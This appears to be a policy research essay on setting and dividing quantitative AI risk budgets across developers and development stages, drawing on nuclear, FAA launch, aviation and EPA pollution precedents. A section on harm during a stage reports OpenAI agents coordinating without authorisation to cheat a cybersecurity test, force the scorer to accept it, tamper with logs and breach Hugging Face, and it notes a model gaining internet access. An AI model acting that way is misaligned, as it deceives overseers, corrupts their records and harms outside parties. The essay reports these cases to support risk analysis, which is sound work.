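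The paper on pre-AI and post-AI baselines describes the same danger across the industry, where the risk each model adds may look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. It recommends that developers say which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it is too high. The last recommendation requires someone to measure the combined risk, and the public can't do that from a developer's reports if they cover only the risk its models add over other companies' models.

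### When competitors set the baseline

Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025, and found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) considered risk relative to competitors' models, explicitly or by implication. The clauses varied a good deal. Microsoft compared how much a model helps attackers with how much available tools do, including open-weight models. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allowed lower security for a model whose abilities were not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. Stelling and colleagues read the same framework as formally allowing comparisons with competitors to justify deployment, and lowered its score for risk tolerance.

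Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this means that neither of two equally capable models could ever reach the threshold, because the scenario could occur with the other one. Similarly, the three developers in the earlier example could each report an increment of zero while the world's risk rose by 80 units.

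Courts have considered this argument before. Williams and colleagues describe a man who worked at five asbestos mines. Exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's operator could claim that he would have fallen ill anyway, but in some jurisdictions a court would hold all the operators liable.

The claim that a company can match a competitor's weaker safeguards without raising the total risk is sometimes true. For deliberate misuse of equally capable models, Williams and colleagues list three conditions:

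- attackers know about the competitor's riskier model;
- they can switch to it easily;
- they gain nothing from using the two models together.

They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold, since models with different strengths can do more harm together. In the invented estimate above, each attempt with a language model has a 10-in-a-million chance of success. If weaker safeguards on a well-known model drew in one more group that had never heard of the competitor's model, and that group made two attempts a year, the risk would rise by 20 units, a fifth of the main budget.

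Other harms fit the argument even less well. Accidents, such as dangerous medical advice, increase with the number of people exposed, so a second careless developer harms more people. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues suppose that one risky model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. A second could roughly double that chance, and escaped models might also exchange code or strengthen each other's harmful behaviour.

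Even when a company could harmlessly match a competitor's weaker safeguards, it can rarely confirm this. It would have to establish that the competitor's model had crossed a capability threshold, that the competitor's safeguards were weaker, and that relaxing its own would make no meaningful difference. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it was still unsure whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. Judging another company's model from published documents is even harder, and commercial pressure gives a company a reason to conclude that its competitor is dangerous and careless.

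#### The current clauses

Anthropic has changed its approach since the GovAI brief appeared. In its May 2025 policy, the company said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would be small. Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, instead sets conditions for using this argument. It defines "marginal risk analysis" as arguing that the risks from Anthropic's systems are relatively lower given those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic finds the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major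 role, the Risk Report needs approval from the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Otherwise, only the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy must approve it.

The policy also commits Anthropic to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. Some of its comparisons with competitors make the policy stricter. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such arguments, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk. These commitments improve on the earlier clause, particularly the duty to disclose absolute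 risk, but they don't limit how much risk the company may add when others are careless.

The clause in OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* applies when another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements, but only after rigorously confirming that the situation has changed and judging that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. OpenAI's planned revision of the framework may change the wording.

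The condition about overall risk is the most important, but it sets no numerical limit. Each adjustment in a series could fall short of a "meaningful" increase even if their total did not, just as ten releases could each stay within 20 units. Williams and colleagues call this gradual increase a "boiling frog" effect. They also describe a faster increase, in which a single careless company prompts the others to relax their safeguards at once. Koessler and colleagues see a similar problem with counting the models competitors are expected to release, because each company could then behave recklessly partly on the assumption that the others will.

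A competitor's model can be useful evidence of what one company's restraint would achieve, but it is a poor baseline for a budget. A regulator could accept that withholding one model would prevent little harm and still record the 80 units that the three models jointly add.

### Limiting the increment and the total together

US nuclear and air-quality regulators already limit increases while tracking what they add up to. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174, last revised in 2018, applies when an operator asks to change the terms of a plant's licence, for example to test a pump less often. The guide's main measure is core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year of an accident that seriously damages the reactor's fuel. The size of the increase the Commission will consider depends on the plant's total core damage frequency.

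| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Condition on the plant's total |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | No calculation of the total required |
| 1 to 10 in a million | Operator must reasonably show a total below 100 in a million |
| More than 10 in a million | Commission would not normally consider the change |

The guide has a second set of limits, ten times stricter, for accidents that release a large amount of radioactivity before people nearby can be evacuated. The Commission's staff and managers give more scrutiny to applications closer to the guide's boundaries, which are not applied mechanically.

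The figures happen to match the example's units of one in a million, although core damage does not necessarily kill anyone. If a developer under similar rules started at zero and added 10 units with each release, the regulator would refuse the tenth because it would bring the total to 100, which is no longer below the ceiling. The regulator would also refuse a 10-unit release from a developer already at 95.

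The smallest category leaves a possible gap, since 100 changes that each add 0.9 in a million would together add 90 in a million without any one requiring a calculated total. The guide deals with this in two ways. If there are signs that a plant's total is considerably above 100 in a million, the operator should look for ways to reduce it instead of increasing it. Operators should also assess each change in light of earlier ones, ideally with a risk model that already includes them, and the guide encourages them to track the cumulative effect.

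The Clean Air Act uses a fixed baseline. In places where the air already meets national standards, its rules limit how far pollution may rise above an initial concentration, and the permitted rise is called an increment. For nitrogen dioxide, the yearly average may rise by up to 2.5 micrograms per cubic metre in the most protected areas, such as large national parks, by 25 in most other places, and by 50 in areas that a state has set aside for more development. An area's baseline date is generally the date of the first complete permit application for a major new source of pollution after a date set in the rules. From then on, increases from factories, traffic and small businesses all use up the same increment, and reductions can restore some of it.

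Concentrations must also stay within the national standard, which for nitrogen dioxide is a yearly average of 53 parts per billion, or about 100 micrograms per cubic metre. A town in the middle category that started at 60 micrograms may go up to 85, but one that started at 90 may go up only to 100, so it cannot use its full 25. If ten factories would each raise the concentration at the same spot by 10 micrograms, the third could not get a permit because it would bring the total rise to 30, even though its own contribution is below 25.

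The nuclear rule is the closer model for loss of control. Core damage can't happen without a reactor, just as loss of control can't happen without AI, so both totals start at zero and the regulator can limit them directly. Cyberattacks are more like air pollution, because several companies add to a background level that the newest one didn't cause. Both rules benefit from better measurements than AI regulators have. Inspectors can sample air, and nuclear engineers have decades of data on how pumps and valves fail.

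Under the air-pollution rules, states usually grant the increment to applicants in the order they apply. A factory that takes 20 of the 25 micrograms therefore leaves 5 for later applicants, unless the state has set some aside as a reserve, like the one in a risk budget.

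## Drawing the boundaries between stages

The fullest precedent for giving successive stages their own risk budgets comes from US space flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, limits the expected number of casualties from each flight. Analysts calculate this number by multiplying the chance of each possible accident by the number of people it would kill or seriously injure, then adding the results. The limit for a launch is 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million, so 10,000 launches at the limit would cause one casualty on average. These figures resemble the units in the invented example, but they measure individual casualties per flight instead of large disasters per year.

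### Merging one set of limits and splitting another

The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) merged the separate launch limits on debris, toxic release and blast into one, and gave launch and reentry, which had shared a single debris limit, separate limits.

The FAA had explained the merger in a proposal in the Federal Register (2014), the government's official journal. Under the old limits, a rocket could fly with a risk of 30 in a million from each of the three hazards, a total of 90 in a million, but one with 31 in a million from debris and none from the other two needed a waiver. The FAA cared about how many people a launch might seriously injure, whichever hazard caused the injuries. All three hazards also follow from the same decision to launch, so separate limits gave nobody an extra chance to stop the launch.

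The FAA originally limited the combined debris risk from launch and reentry to 30 in a million, because separate limits of 30 would have allowed a total of 60. It recognised possible exceptions, such as a mission with a different operator for each phase, or one where intervening events or time made the two risks sufficiently independent. In 2010 SpaceX needed a waiver for the first commercially launched vehicle to return from orbit, because the combined risk was 47 in a million, although each phase alone was below 30. The FAA granted it because the vehicle would run a health check in orbit, and SpaceX would use the results to decide whether to bring it down.

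By 2014 the FAA wanted to treat every return from orbit this way. An operator may have several return paths and need not choose one until the launch is over, and a different company may run the return. The FAA saw no reason for a launch that could no longer be changed to restrict that choice. The two phases also endanger different people, since launches mainly threaten those near the site or under the flight path, while reentry spreads risk across a wide band of latitudes.

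A single limit also made reentry look safer when the rocket was less reliable. Suppose reentry carries a risk of 100 in a million, but one launch in five fails before reaching orbit. Averaged over all planned missions, reentry adds a risk of only 80 in a million. With a separate limit, the operator has to assess reentry on the assumption that the launch succeeded. The same correction makes sense for AI, so a release team that gives its model a 50% chance of shipping shouldn't halve its estimate of the risk of shipping it.

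The FAA's point about launches that nobody can change is harder to apply to AI. Once a vehicle is in orbit, its launch poses little further danger. But after a training run ends, someone may have stolen the weights, or the model may contain dangerous knowledge, so the release team can't treat the training risk as past.

The FAA's original worry about the total was correct, but the agency accepted that a mission with a return may now reach 200 in a million. It relied heavily on the experience of the US Air Force and NASA, which had each adopted a separate limit of 100 in a million for each phase in 2010. Rounding allows an even higher total. The FAA expresses each limit to one significant digit, so a calculated risk of 149 in a million still passes, and two phases at that level would reach 298. ACTA, a company that analyses launch risks, objected that rounding in effect raised the limit by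 half. The FAA replied that the estimates were too uncertain for the difference to be meaningful. For one SpaceX flight, two equally valid methods had given chances of failure that differed by about 40%.

Neither budget limits how many rockets may fly. SpARC, an industry committee that advises the FAA on its licensing rules, says the agency has raised the idea of an annual risk budget for the whole industry, with a limit for each mission that depends on what the vehicle can carry. Some members were interested, but the committee did not unanimously agree on any approach.

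### Flights with no decision in the middle

A suborbital flight goes up and comes down without entering orbit. Sierra Nevada, a spacecraft company, wanted separate limits for launch and reentry on such flights because each required independent operational decisions. XCOR, which was developing a suborbital vehicle, argued that reentry was inevitable after launch, that nothing intervened between them, and that in most designs they were only about four minutes apart. The FAA agreed with XCOR and kept one limit for the whole flight.

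XCOR's argument is also more convincing for AI. A boundary between stages needs a decision about whether to continue. Operational decisions, such as how to steer or when to fire an engine, are not enough, because a team may make many of them during a phase it cannot call off.

SpaceX's early Starship test flights almost reached orbit before coming down in the Indian Ocean, so the FAA treated each as suborbital, with a single risk limit of 100 in a million from liftoff to landing. In July 2024 the agency granted a waiver (Federal Register, 2024) that allows launch and reentry to each reach 100 in a million, and the whole flight to reach 200, as long as Starship keeps to its near-orbital path and its debris, in normal flight, would fall in open ocean. Launch ends and reentry begins when the upper stage first shuts down its engines.

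By the FAA's reasoning in 2016, such a flight should have kept a single budget. After the engines stop, gravity brings Starship down whatever anyone decides, and the FAA noted that this return, unlike one from orbit, involves no final health check. The FAA based its safety argument on a comparison with an orbital mission. A Starship that failed in orbit could come down at random, and the FAA put the public risk of that at 40 to 50 times the limit, or roughly 4,000 to 5,000 in a million. The near-orbital path avoids this risk, and any hazardous debris would almost certainly land in the Indian Ocean. The FAA concluded that the public would face less risk than from an orbital mission with a separate return. It also considered NASA's need for Starship in its programme to return astronauts to the Moon.

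| Type of flight | Limit on expected casualties, in a million | Decision between launch and reentry |
|---|---|---|
| Return from orbit, before 2016 | 30 for both phases together, debris only | Health check |
| Return from orbit, since 2016 | 100 for each phase | Health check |
| Suborbital flight | 100 for the whole flight | None |
| Near-orbital Starship flight, under the waiver | 100 for each phase | None |

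The FAA had a good reason to prefer the near-orbital path, but that reason supports a higher total for these flights more than it supports a second budget. A flight with a risk of 90 from launch and 80 from reentry would have failed under the old limit and passes under the waiver, although the danger is the same. The original boundary was also flawed, because SpaceX could in principle have gained a second budget by flying slightly faster and reaching orbit, where the much larger risk of a random fall begins.

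An AI regulator could create the same incentive by granting an allowance for each stage. A developer could then add an internal review halfway through fine-tuning, call the two halves separate stages and claim another allowance. In the invented example, the total stays at 100 units however many stages there are, so adding a stage only divides that total further.

### The risk that belongs to neither budget

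ACTA supported separate assessments of launch and reentry, but it noticed that neither budget covered a failure to start a planned return. If a vehicle fails its health check and nobody can restore it, its orbit eventually decays and it may fall out of control. The FAA conceded that it does not regulate this risk and explained that it can't, because the law lets it license only purposeful reentries. The estimate for Starship puts a risk of this type at about 20 times the two budgets combined.

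Moving a boundary can also exclude a risk from the total without making anyone safer. In 2014 the FAA allowed a test flight of the Orion spacecraft a risk of about 165 in a million. The FAA's *Office of Commercial Space Transportation; Amended Waiver for Launch and Mission Risk* (2014) then raised the figure to 218 to account for an upper stage that would fall back uncontrolled. Two years later the agency decided that it should not have counted the upper stage, because launch risk ends when the vehicle reaches orbit, although the stage was equally dangerous either way.

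If a rocket drops its first stage before reaching orbit, the FAA counts the stage's fall as launch risk no matter when it lands. The agency assigns that harm to the phase that caused it, even if the harm occurs after the phase has ended.

The current rule, which governs all commercial launch and reentry licences, still leaves a gap between the two budgets. Under *Safety Requirements* in the eCFR, the online federal code, the launch limits for an orbital flight end at orbital insertion and the reentry limits begin at the final health check. Under a separate clause, disposal must meet the reentry limits or target a broad area of ocean. SpARC wants the reentry licence to start only with the manoeuvre meant to bring the vehicle down, because checks and other operations in orbit don't endanger the public. If that manoeuvre fails and the operator gives up, the licence would end once the vehicle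 had been made safe in orbit. That may be sensible for a healthy vehicle, but it wouldn't address the vehicle ACTA described.

### Testing a boundary in AI development

The FAA's cases suggest placing a boundary where someone has the authority to stop and receives new information that could change their mind. The health check supplies such information. In AI development, the end of training is a boundary if someone examines the model and can refuse to take it further. If fine-tuning starts automatically when training finishes, the two form a single stage, even if different teams run them. A release review held after the company has promised the model to customers is a doubtful boundary, because the reviewers could refuse in principle but a developer should probably not rely on their doing so.

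Where to draw a boundary also depends on whether a later decision can undo the earlier step. A developer can delete a model it has trained, provided nobody has copied the weights, and can withdraw a hosted model or cut off a customer. It makes sense to assess downstream use of a hosted model separately because the developer can still act on what it learns. Publishing the weights is closer to launching a suborbital rocket, because the developer can't make any further decisions about how they are used, although other companies and attackers will. The release team should therefore count all later use before it publishes. If the example's 100 units were split equally, that use would have to fit within the 50 units for release and downstream use combined.

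Harms that fall between stages are the hardest to find, because each team can truthfully say that they happened outside its part of the work. They can arise during internal use, for example, when a company lets its employees use a model for months after fine-tuning and before release. OpenAI treats internal deployment as a separate stage, but the four stages in the invented example have no obvious place for it.

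Another gap can exist even when a gate works as intended. If the release team refuses a model because it is too dangerous, the model uses none of the release share. But its weights remain on the company's servers, where a thief could copy them or an employee could put the model to work, much like the vehicle that failed its health check and stayed in orbit. A similar problem arises when a developer retires a model but keeps the weights. A regulator whose powers began only at release might have to give the same answer as the FAA in both cases.

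The simplest fix is to have each stage last until the next one begins or the developer destroys the model. The table applies this rule to the invented example.

| Stage in the invented example | Begins when | Also covers |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer starts the training run | Tests during the run; storage of a model that goes no further |
| Fine-tuning | Someone approves the trained model for further work | Later tests, internal use, and storage of a model refused for release |
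| Release | Executives approve access for outsiders | Direct use of the developer's service; all later use if the weights are public |
| Downstream use, hosted models only | Another company decides to build on the model | That company's product and its own fine-tuning |

This gives every period an owner, but it makes fine-tuning a large and varied stage. A developer that uses its models heavily inside the company would do better to make internal use a fifth stage, with its own decision at the start. Any list will still miss some harms, which is one reason to hold part of the budget in reserve.

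### Harm that occurs during a stage

The best-documented case of harm before release is the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. Two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a several-day hack that the agents coordinated on a shared message board without authorisation.

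A summary by Greenblatt (2026) describes an incident between 7 and 13 July that involved about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox. Within four hours, the agents had found a general way to cheat on the cybersecurity test they were taking. They then worked for days to make the scoring system accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

The investigation was short, and OpenAI set the scope of the incident as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues list a longer period for their own report, 26 June to 13 July. They state that, apart from what they note in the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They had better access than outsiders usually have to a developer's internal tests, though six days is not long for an incident on this scale.

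The September incident, in which a model gained limited access to the internet, happened during a training run. Its consequences appear to have been smaller, but it shows that models can be dangerous outside formal tests. Both incidents count as harm, or a near miss, during a stage. Neither came close to killing 1,000 people, so neither is the type of event limited in the invented example, but they do affect the estimate of how likely such an event is. A developer that had assumed zero risk from its training and testing stages because the model was sealed off would now have to raise that estimate.

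The attempt to tamper with logs also matters because a developer estimates a stage's risk partly from records of what went wrong, including near misses. If the models can alter those records, the stage may look safer than it is, and a share of the limit based on them would be too large. Records that the models cannot alter would be more reliable.

### Harm that a stage makes possible later

An incident's cause may lie in an earlier stage than the one in which it occurs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out whether agents' misbehaviour stems from particular reinforcement learning runs that rewarded it, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the cause. If such a run was responsible for the July breach, the breach started in training even though it occurred in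 testing, and stricter controls on the test alone would leave the cause in place. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so a developer will often have to record a harm before it knows the cause.

With hazardous knowledge, the cause and the harm are even further apart. Suppose a model learns from its training data how to help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody is hurt during training, and possibly nobody during fine-tuning, but two years after release an attacker uses the model to plan an attack. If the developer assigns each harm to the stage in which it happens, all of this risk counts against the release stage's share of the limit. The training team's own share then gives it no reason to leave the dangerous material out.

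Counting all the harm against training's share of the limit has the opposite fault. The release team decides whether to release the model, who may use it and whether to screen their requests. If misuse didn't count against the release team's share, the team could give everyone access without using any of that share.

One workable rule is to assign each harm to the last stage at which someone responsible for the model could still have prevented it. The FAA similarly counts a rocket's falling first stage as launch risk because nobody gets another chance to decide about it. The following cases are invented.

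| Invented harm | Last chance to prevent it | Stage charged |
|---|---|---|
| A model under test during fine-tuning causes a deadly failure in an outside system | During the test | Fine-tuning |
| An attacker uses weights stolen during training | Before the theft | Training |
| An attacker gets help from the developer's hosted service | While the service is running | Release |
| An attacker gets help from published weights | Before publication | Release |
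| An attacker gets help through another company's product | While that company or the developer can block it | Downstream use |

The rule counts each harm once, so the same misuse doesn't appear in two teams' totals. Applying it is also easier than finding the original cause, because the developer usually knows who could have stopped the model even when it doesn't know why the model behaved as it did. The last row leaves open how two companies should share the responsibility if either could have acted. The companies would have to settle that by contract, or a regulator would have to set a rule.

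The rule still doesn't account well enough for choices made early. In the invented example, suppose the released model would add 45 units of risk if its training data included the hazardous material, and 15 if it did not. The rule counts all of that added risk against the release share. If that share is 25 units, the training team's choice of data determines whether the release team can stay within it, but that choice uses up none of the training share.

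The training team should therefore estimate, before the run begins, how much risk its choices would add at later stages. Here it would report 30 units, the difference between 45 and 15. The developer would use that figure to decide whether to include the material, but would not add it to the 45 units assigned to release, which already include it. An allocation method could instead assign some of those 45 units to training, as long as it subtracted the same number from release. Under either method, the estimate has to come before training because the release team can only limit access or refuse release afterward. A refused model still has to be stored, and a thief who copied its weights would also get the hazardous knowledge.

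## Splitting the total into shares

A developer can use an estimate of later harm to see how much one training choice would reduce the risk the release team can take. Someone still has to divide the total to set how much risk each team may use.

### The case for additive shares

A share gives a team a limit it can act on. A fine-tuning team with a limit of 10 units for its own work can estimate the risk of a planned run and change the plan if the estimate is higher. It could do little with an instruction to keep the whole model below 100 units, because most of the total depends on other people's decisions.

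Shares also make trade-offs visible. In the invented example, suppose the release team wants to open the model to anonymous users, which would add 8 units. If the team has already used its whole share, it must remove 8 units elsewhere or persuade another team to give up 8 of its own. Someone then has to decide whether anonymous access is worth what the other team would lose.

The last argument is that a developer who measures risk in the same unit at every stage can compare how much risk a million dollars of safety work removes at each. If a million dollars removes one unit at release but only a third of a unit in training, the next million should go to release.

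The Delegation Risk Framework's *Quantified Risk Budgeting*, an online proposal for AI, says an improvised division can leave a gap, where the total risk exceeds the sum of the budgets, or waste, where the budgets exceed the risk the system can bear. The proposal would avoid both by borrowing methods from finance and nuclear engineering. In finance, a holding's contribution to a portfolio's risk is its size multiplied by the rate at which total risk rises as the holding grows. Nuclear engineers turn a target for the whole system into targets for its parts by using fault trees, which diagram how component failures combine into a system failure. The proposal concedes that the financial method had notable failures in 2008, and that verification is the weakest link for AI.

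Those concessions matter because all three arguments assume that a team's estimate of 10 units is meaningful. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes a more modest claim, that even approximate numbers often lead to more consistent decisions than purely qualitative analysis. This claim is easier to defend for AI at present.

### Where aviation's one in a billion comes from

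Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for a catastrophic failure is itself a share of a larger total. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces it to the British regulators who certified Concorde. In the 1960s they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours, and roughly estimated that 10% came from hazards in the aircraft's systems. They concluded that all such hazards together should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 failure conditions (states such as the loss of all flight controls) that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

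1 in 1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight-hour

The regulators chose this shortcut because analysing every hazard and adding up the results was too burdensome. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guidance document, explains that nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets the total until engineers have analysed all its systems together. It calls the figure of 100 arbitrary, but a fixed share lets brake designers start work before anyone has finished the flight controls.

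The division assumes that the count of conditions is about right and that their probabilities add. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have a total probability of three in 10 million, three times the intended total. The division also ignores how hard each condition is to prevent. The FAA accepts results up to about three times the limit as still "on the order of" one in a billion, so even 100 conditions could together reach three times the intended total while each passed its own check.

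The FAA doesn't claim that the division guarantees the total. It states that the numbers are not goals for the accident rate. It keeps them because aircraft designed with them and other safeguards have proved acceptably safe in service. One of those safeguards is the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. The British regulators never applied the one-in-a-billion figure to single failures, however unlikely. An equivalent rule for AI would stop a developer from relying on a single filter to prevent a mass-casualty attack, even if the filter's estimated chance of failure fell within the release share.

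The numbers also apply only to hazards that engineers can control statistically, such as parts that fail at known rates. For complex software, the FAA and manufacturers also rely on development assurance, meaning checks on how engineers specify, build and test the system. An AI model is more like the software, because a flaw in its weights is present in every copy and no maintenance record shows how often it will cause harm.

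Aircraft makers verify their early allocations. They first identify what the aircraft and each system must do, classify the ways those functions could fail, and analyse the proposed designs against the resulting requirements. Once the systems exist, engineers assess each finished design, then review the assessments together to check the whole aircraft. They also check whether failures are independent by looking for equipment installed too close together, outside events such as a fire or a bird strike that could disable several systems, and design or maintenance errors that several systems share.

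According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, developers of automated vehicles may have to adjust the shares during development as they learn how safely the system actually performs. Similarly, once an AI developer had a trained model to test, it could replace some of the guesses it made before training.

### Four ways to set the sizes

Engineers use the term apportionment for dividing a reliability target among a system's parts. The aviation regulators used the simplest form, equal shares. US states do something similar when they clean up a river. They set a total maximum daily load, which is the most of a pollutant the river can receive and still meet its water-quality standard, and divide it among sources such as factories, sewage plants and farms. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has listed 19 ways to do this for sources that need permits, and accepts any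 reasonable method that meets the state's standards. The EPA's *Allocations* suggests weighing factors such as each source's contribution, cost-effectiveness, fairness and technical feasibility.

The invented example can show how much the choice matters. Suppose the regulator keeps 20 of the 100 units in reserve, leaving 80 for the stages. Without further safety work, the model would add 160 units, so the developer and its customers must remove at least half of that.

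| Invented stage | Risk before further work | Cost of removing one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Training, testing and internal use | 30 | $3 million |
| Developer fine-tuning | 10 | $5 million |
| Release and hosted use | 80 | $1 million for the first 50, then $6 million |
| Downstream modification and use | 40 | $2 million for the first 20, then $6 million |

The next table compares equal shares, shares in proportion to current risk, and the shares that bring the total to 80 at the lowest cost.

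| Invented stage | Equal | Proportional | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, testing and internal use | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Developer fine-tuning | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Release and hosted use | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Downstream modification and use | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Cost of meeting the shares | $180 million | $150 million | $120 million |

Setting equal shares requires only the number of stages, so this method suits a regulator with very little information. In this example, fine-tuning gets 10 units it doesn't need, while the release team pays $60 million to remove its last 10. The total falls to 70, but at the highest cost of the three methods.

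Proportional shares favour whoever has done least so far, even though requiring every stage to halve its risk looks fair. If the fine-tuning team had not already cut its risk from 20 to 10, its share would be about 9 units instead of 5. The EPA lists earlier reductions as a separate factor for states to consider, along with small organisations' ability to pay. Ability to pay would matter downstream, where a two-person company may build on the same model as a bank.

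The lowest-cost method removes units wherever they are cheapest to remove, first at release, then downstream, then in training. It reaches the same total as proportional shares for $30 million less. But it also needs the most information, and few developers could fill in the cost column with any confidence. A team that exaggerated its costs would also get a larger share.

A fourth method gives each share to whoever can control the risk, but it works better as a check on the other three than as a formula. The cheapest downstream reductions may depend on companies that have no reason to make them, or that the regulator can't reach. If half of the 40 downstream units came from such companies, nobody would enforce that part of the downstream share. The release team could refuse these companies access, so those 20 units should move from the downstream share to the release team's. This agrees with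 the rule of assigning harm to the last stage at which someone responsible could have prevented it.

For AI, it is probably best to settle who controls what first, then set shares by cost where the estimates are good enough and use equal shares otherwise.

The EPA adds a condition that applies to all four. A state can set the total first and divide it later only if every kilogram of pollutant does the same damage. Otherwise, it must set the total and the allocations together. A kilogram may do more damage from one source than from another, depending on where and when it enters the river. The example's units measure the final harm, so every unit is equally bad. But a team will often prefer to limit something it can count, such as the number of dangerous requests in every 10,000 that get past a filter. One such failure does more harm with a more capable model, so the regulator could not set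 a safe total number of failures without knowing which model the filter protects.

### Dividing by type of harm first

A regulator can also divide the total by outcome before dividing it among teams. Warg, Skoglund and colleagues (2020) proposed this for automated driving in *The quantitative risk norm*. For road vehicles, engineers usually work through driving situations and rate the hazards in each. An automated vehicle may face too many situations for that, and its own decisions, such as slowing down or keeping its distance, affect how often it meets a hazard.

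Their alternative starts with classes of consequence, such as minor injury or death, and sets a maximum frequency for each. Engineers then define types of incident, such as hitting a pedestrian, and assign them to the classes. The limit for each incident type becomes a safety goal for the vehicle. Warg and colleagues see completeness as the main benefit, because engineers can show that the goals cover the relevant harm without listing every situation where it might occur.

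*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) extends the method by turning such a limit into a requirement for a single encounter. The maximum chance of hitting a pedestrian in one encounter equals the average time between encounters divided by the minimum average time allowed between accidents. As an invented example, suppose the norm allows one collision of a given severity per 10 million hours. If a pedestrian steps in front of the car every 100 hours in a city, the car may hit at most one in 100,000. If this happens every 10,000 hours on a motorway, the limit is one in 1,000. Both limits allow the same accident rate per hour, so the overall limit holds however the car divides its time between the two roads.

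For AI, a regulator could first divide the 100 units among biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and a category for everything else. This would make it harder to forget a type of harm and would match how developers already organise their risk assessments. The regulator would still need to give each stage a share, because a release team's decisions about access cover all these harms at once, and a single type of attack can depend on decisions at every stage.

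The AI regulator would also lack the driving engineers' best data, which come from counting frequent events such as a car's encounters with pedestrians. Attempts to kill 1,000 people are rare and usually secret, but more frequent events could still help. Gyllenhammar and Fredriksson developed a way to assess whether an automated vehicle is meeting its risk norm while it drives, given its own abilities and outside conditions. Their case study combines two types of loss with one warning event, a jaywalking pedestrian. The provider of a hosted model could similarly track attempted misuse and revise its risk estimate between formal reviews.

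### The reserve

River regulators don't hand out the whole of a total maximum daily load. The EPA gives this formula:

TMDL = ΣWLA + ΣLA + MOS

TMDL is the total maximum daily load. The wasteload allocations (WLA) go to sources with an identifiable outlet, such as factory pipes. The load allocations (LA) go to diffuse sources, such as farmland, and to natural background pollution. MOS is the margin of safety, which US law requires to account for "any lack of knowledge" about how discharge limits relate to water quality, as the court noted in *Friends of the Earth v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*.

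*Third Party TMDLs* (Werbach, 2010) illustrates the formula with a total of 100 pounds, split into 15 for the margin, 60 for diffuse sources and 25 for identifiable ones. The state sets the margin aside before it decides the allocations. Margins have no standard size and have ranged from 5% to more than 40% of the total. The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency recommends larger margins where the information is more uncertain.

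The state can also make the margin implicit by using cautious assumptions in its calculations and subtracting nothing at the end. For an AI budget, an explicit reserve seems better. If four teams each inflate their estimates by an amount they consider prudent, nobody knows how large the combined margin is, and a team under pressure can drop its caution without anyone noticing.

Water regulators disagree on whether the margin may also provide for growth. Werbach rules this out because the margin covers uncertainty, which remains when a new factory applies for a permit. The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency's *Overview of TMDLs* adds a separate term for growth, called reserve capacity. *Approaches to Defining TMDL Margins of Safety*, however, allows an explicit margin to include capacity for unknown population growth. Werbach's position is safer for AI. A developer that expects to add a product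 next year should leave room for it in a stage's share. If it uses the margin instead, it loses its protection against error just as the model reaches more users.

The example's reserve of 20 units has to cover estimation errors, interactions between stages and routes to harm that nobody has thought of. If the stages use all 80 of their units, the reserve is enough only if the true risk is no more than 25% above the estimates, and current estimates for AI are much less accurate than that. To allow for estimates that may be three times too low, the regulator would have to limit the stages to about 33 units and keep 67 in reserve. *Quantified Risk Budgeting* mentions safety factors of 100 to 1,000 in pharmacology, which would leave the stages one unit at most.

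### An AI budget divided by component

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, write an AI risk budget explicitly as a sum. CENTRY is a statistical model for monitoring an AI system in use. It divides the system's risk among datasets (D), hardware (H), and models and algorithms (M):

R ≈ R(D) + R(H) + R(M)

B = B(D) + B(H) + B(M)

R is the harm expected over a set period, and B is the most the organisation will accept. The system stays within the total budget if R ≤ B. CENTRY also applies a separate cap to each component, so that R(D) ≤ B(D), R(H) ≤ B(H) and R(M) ≤ B(M).

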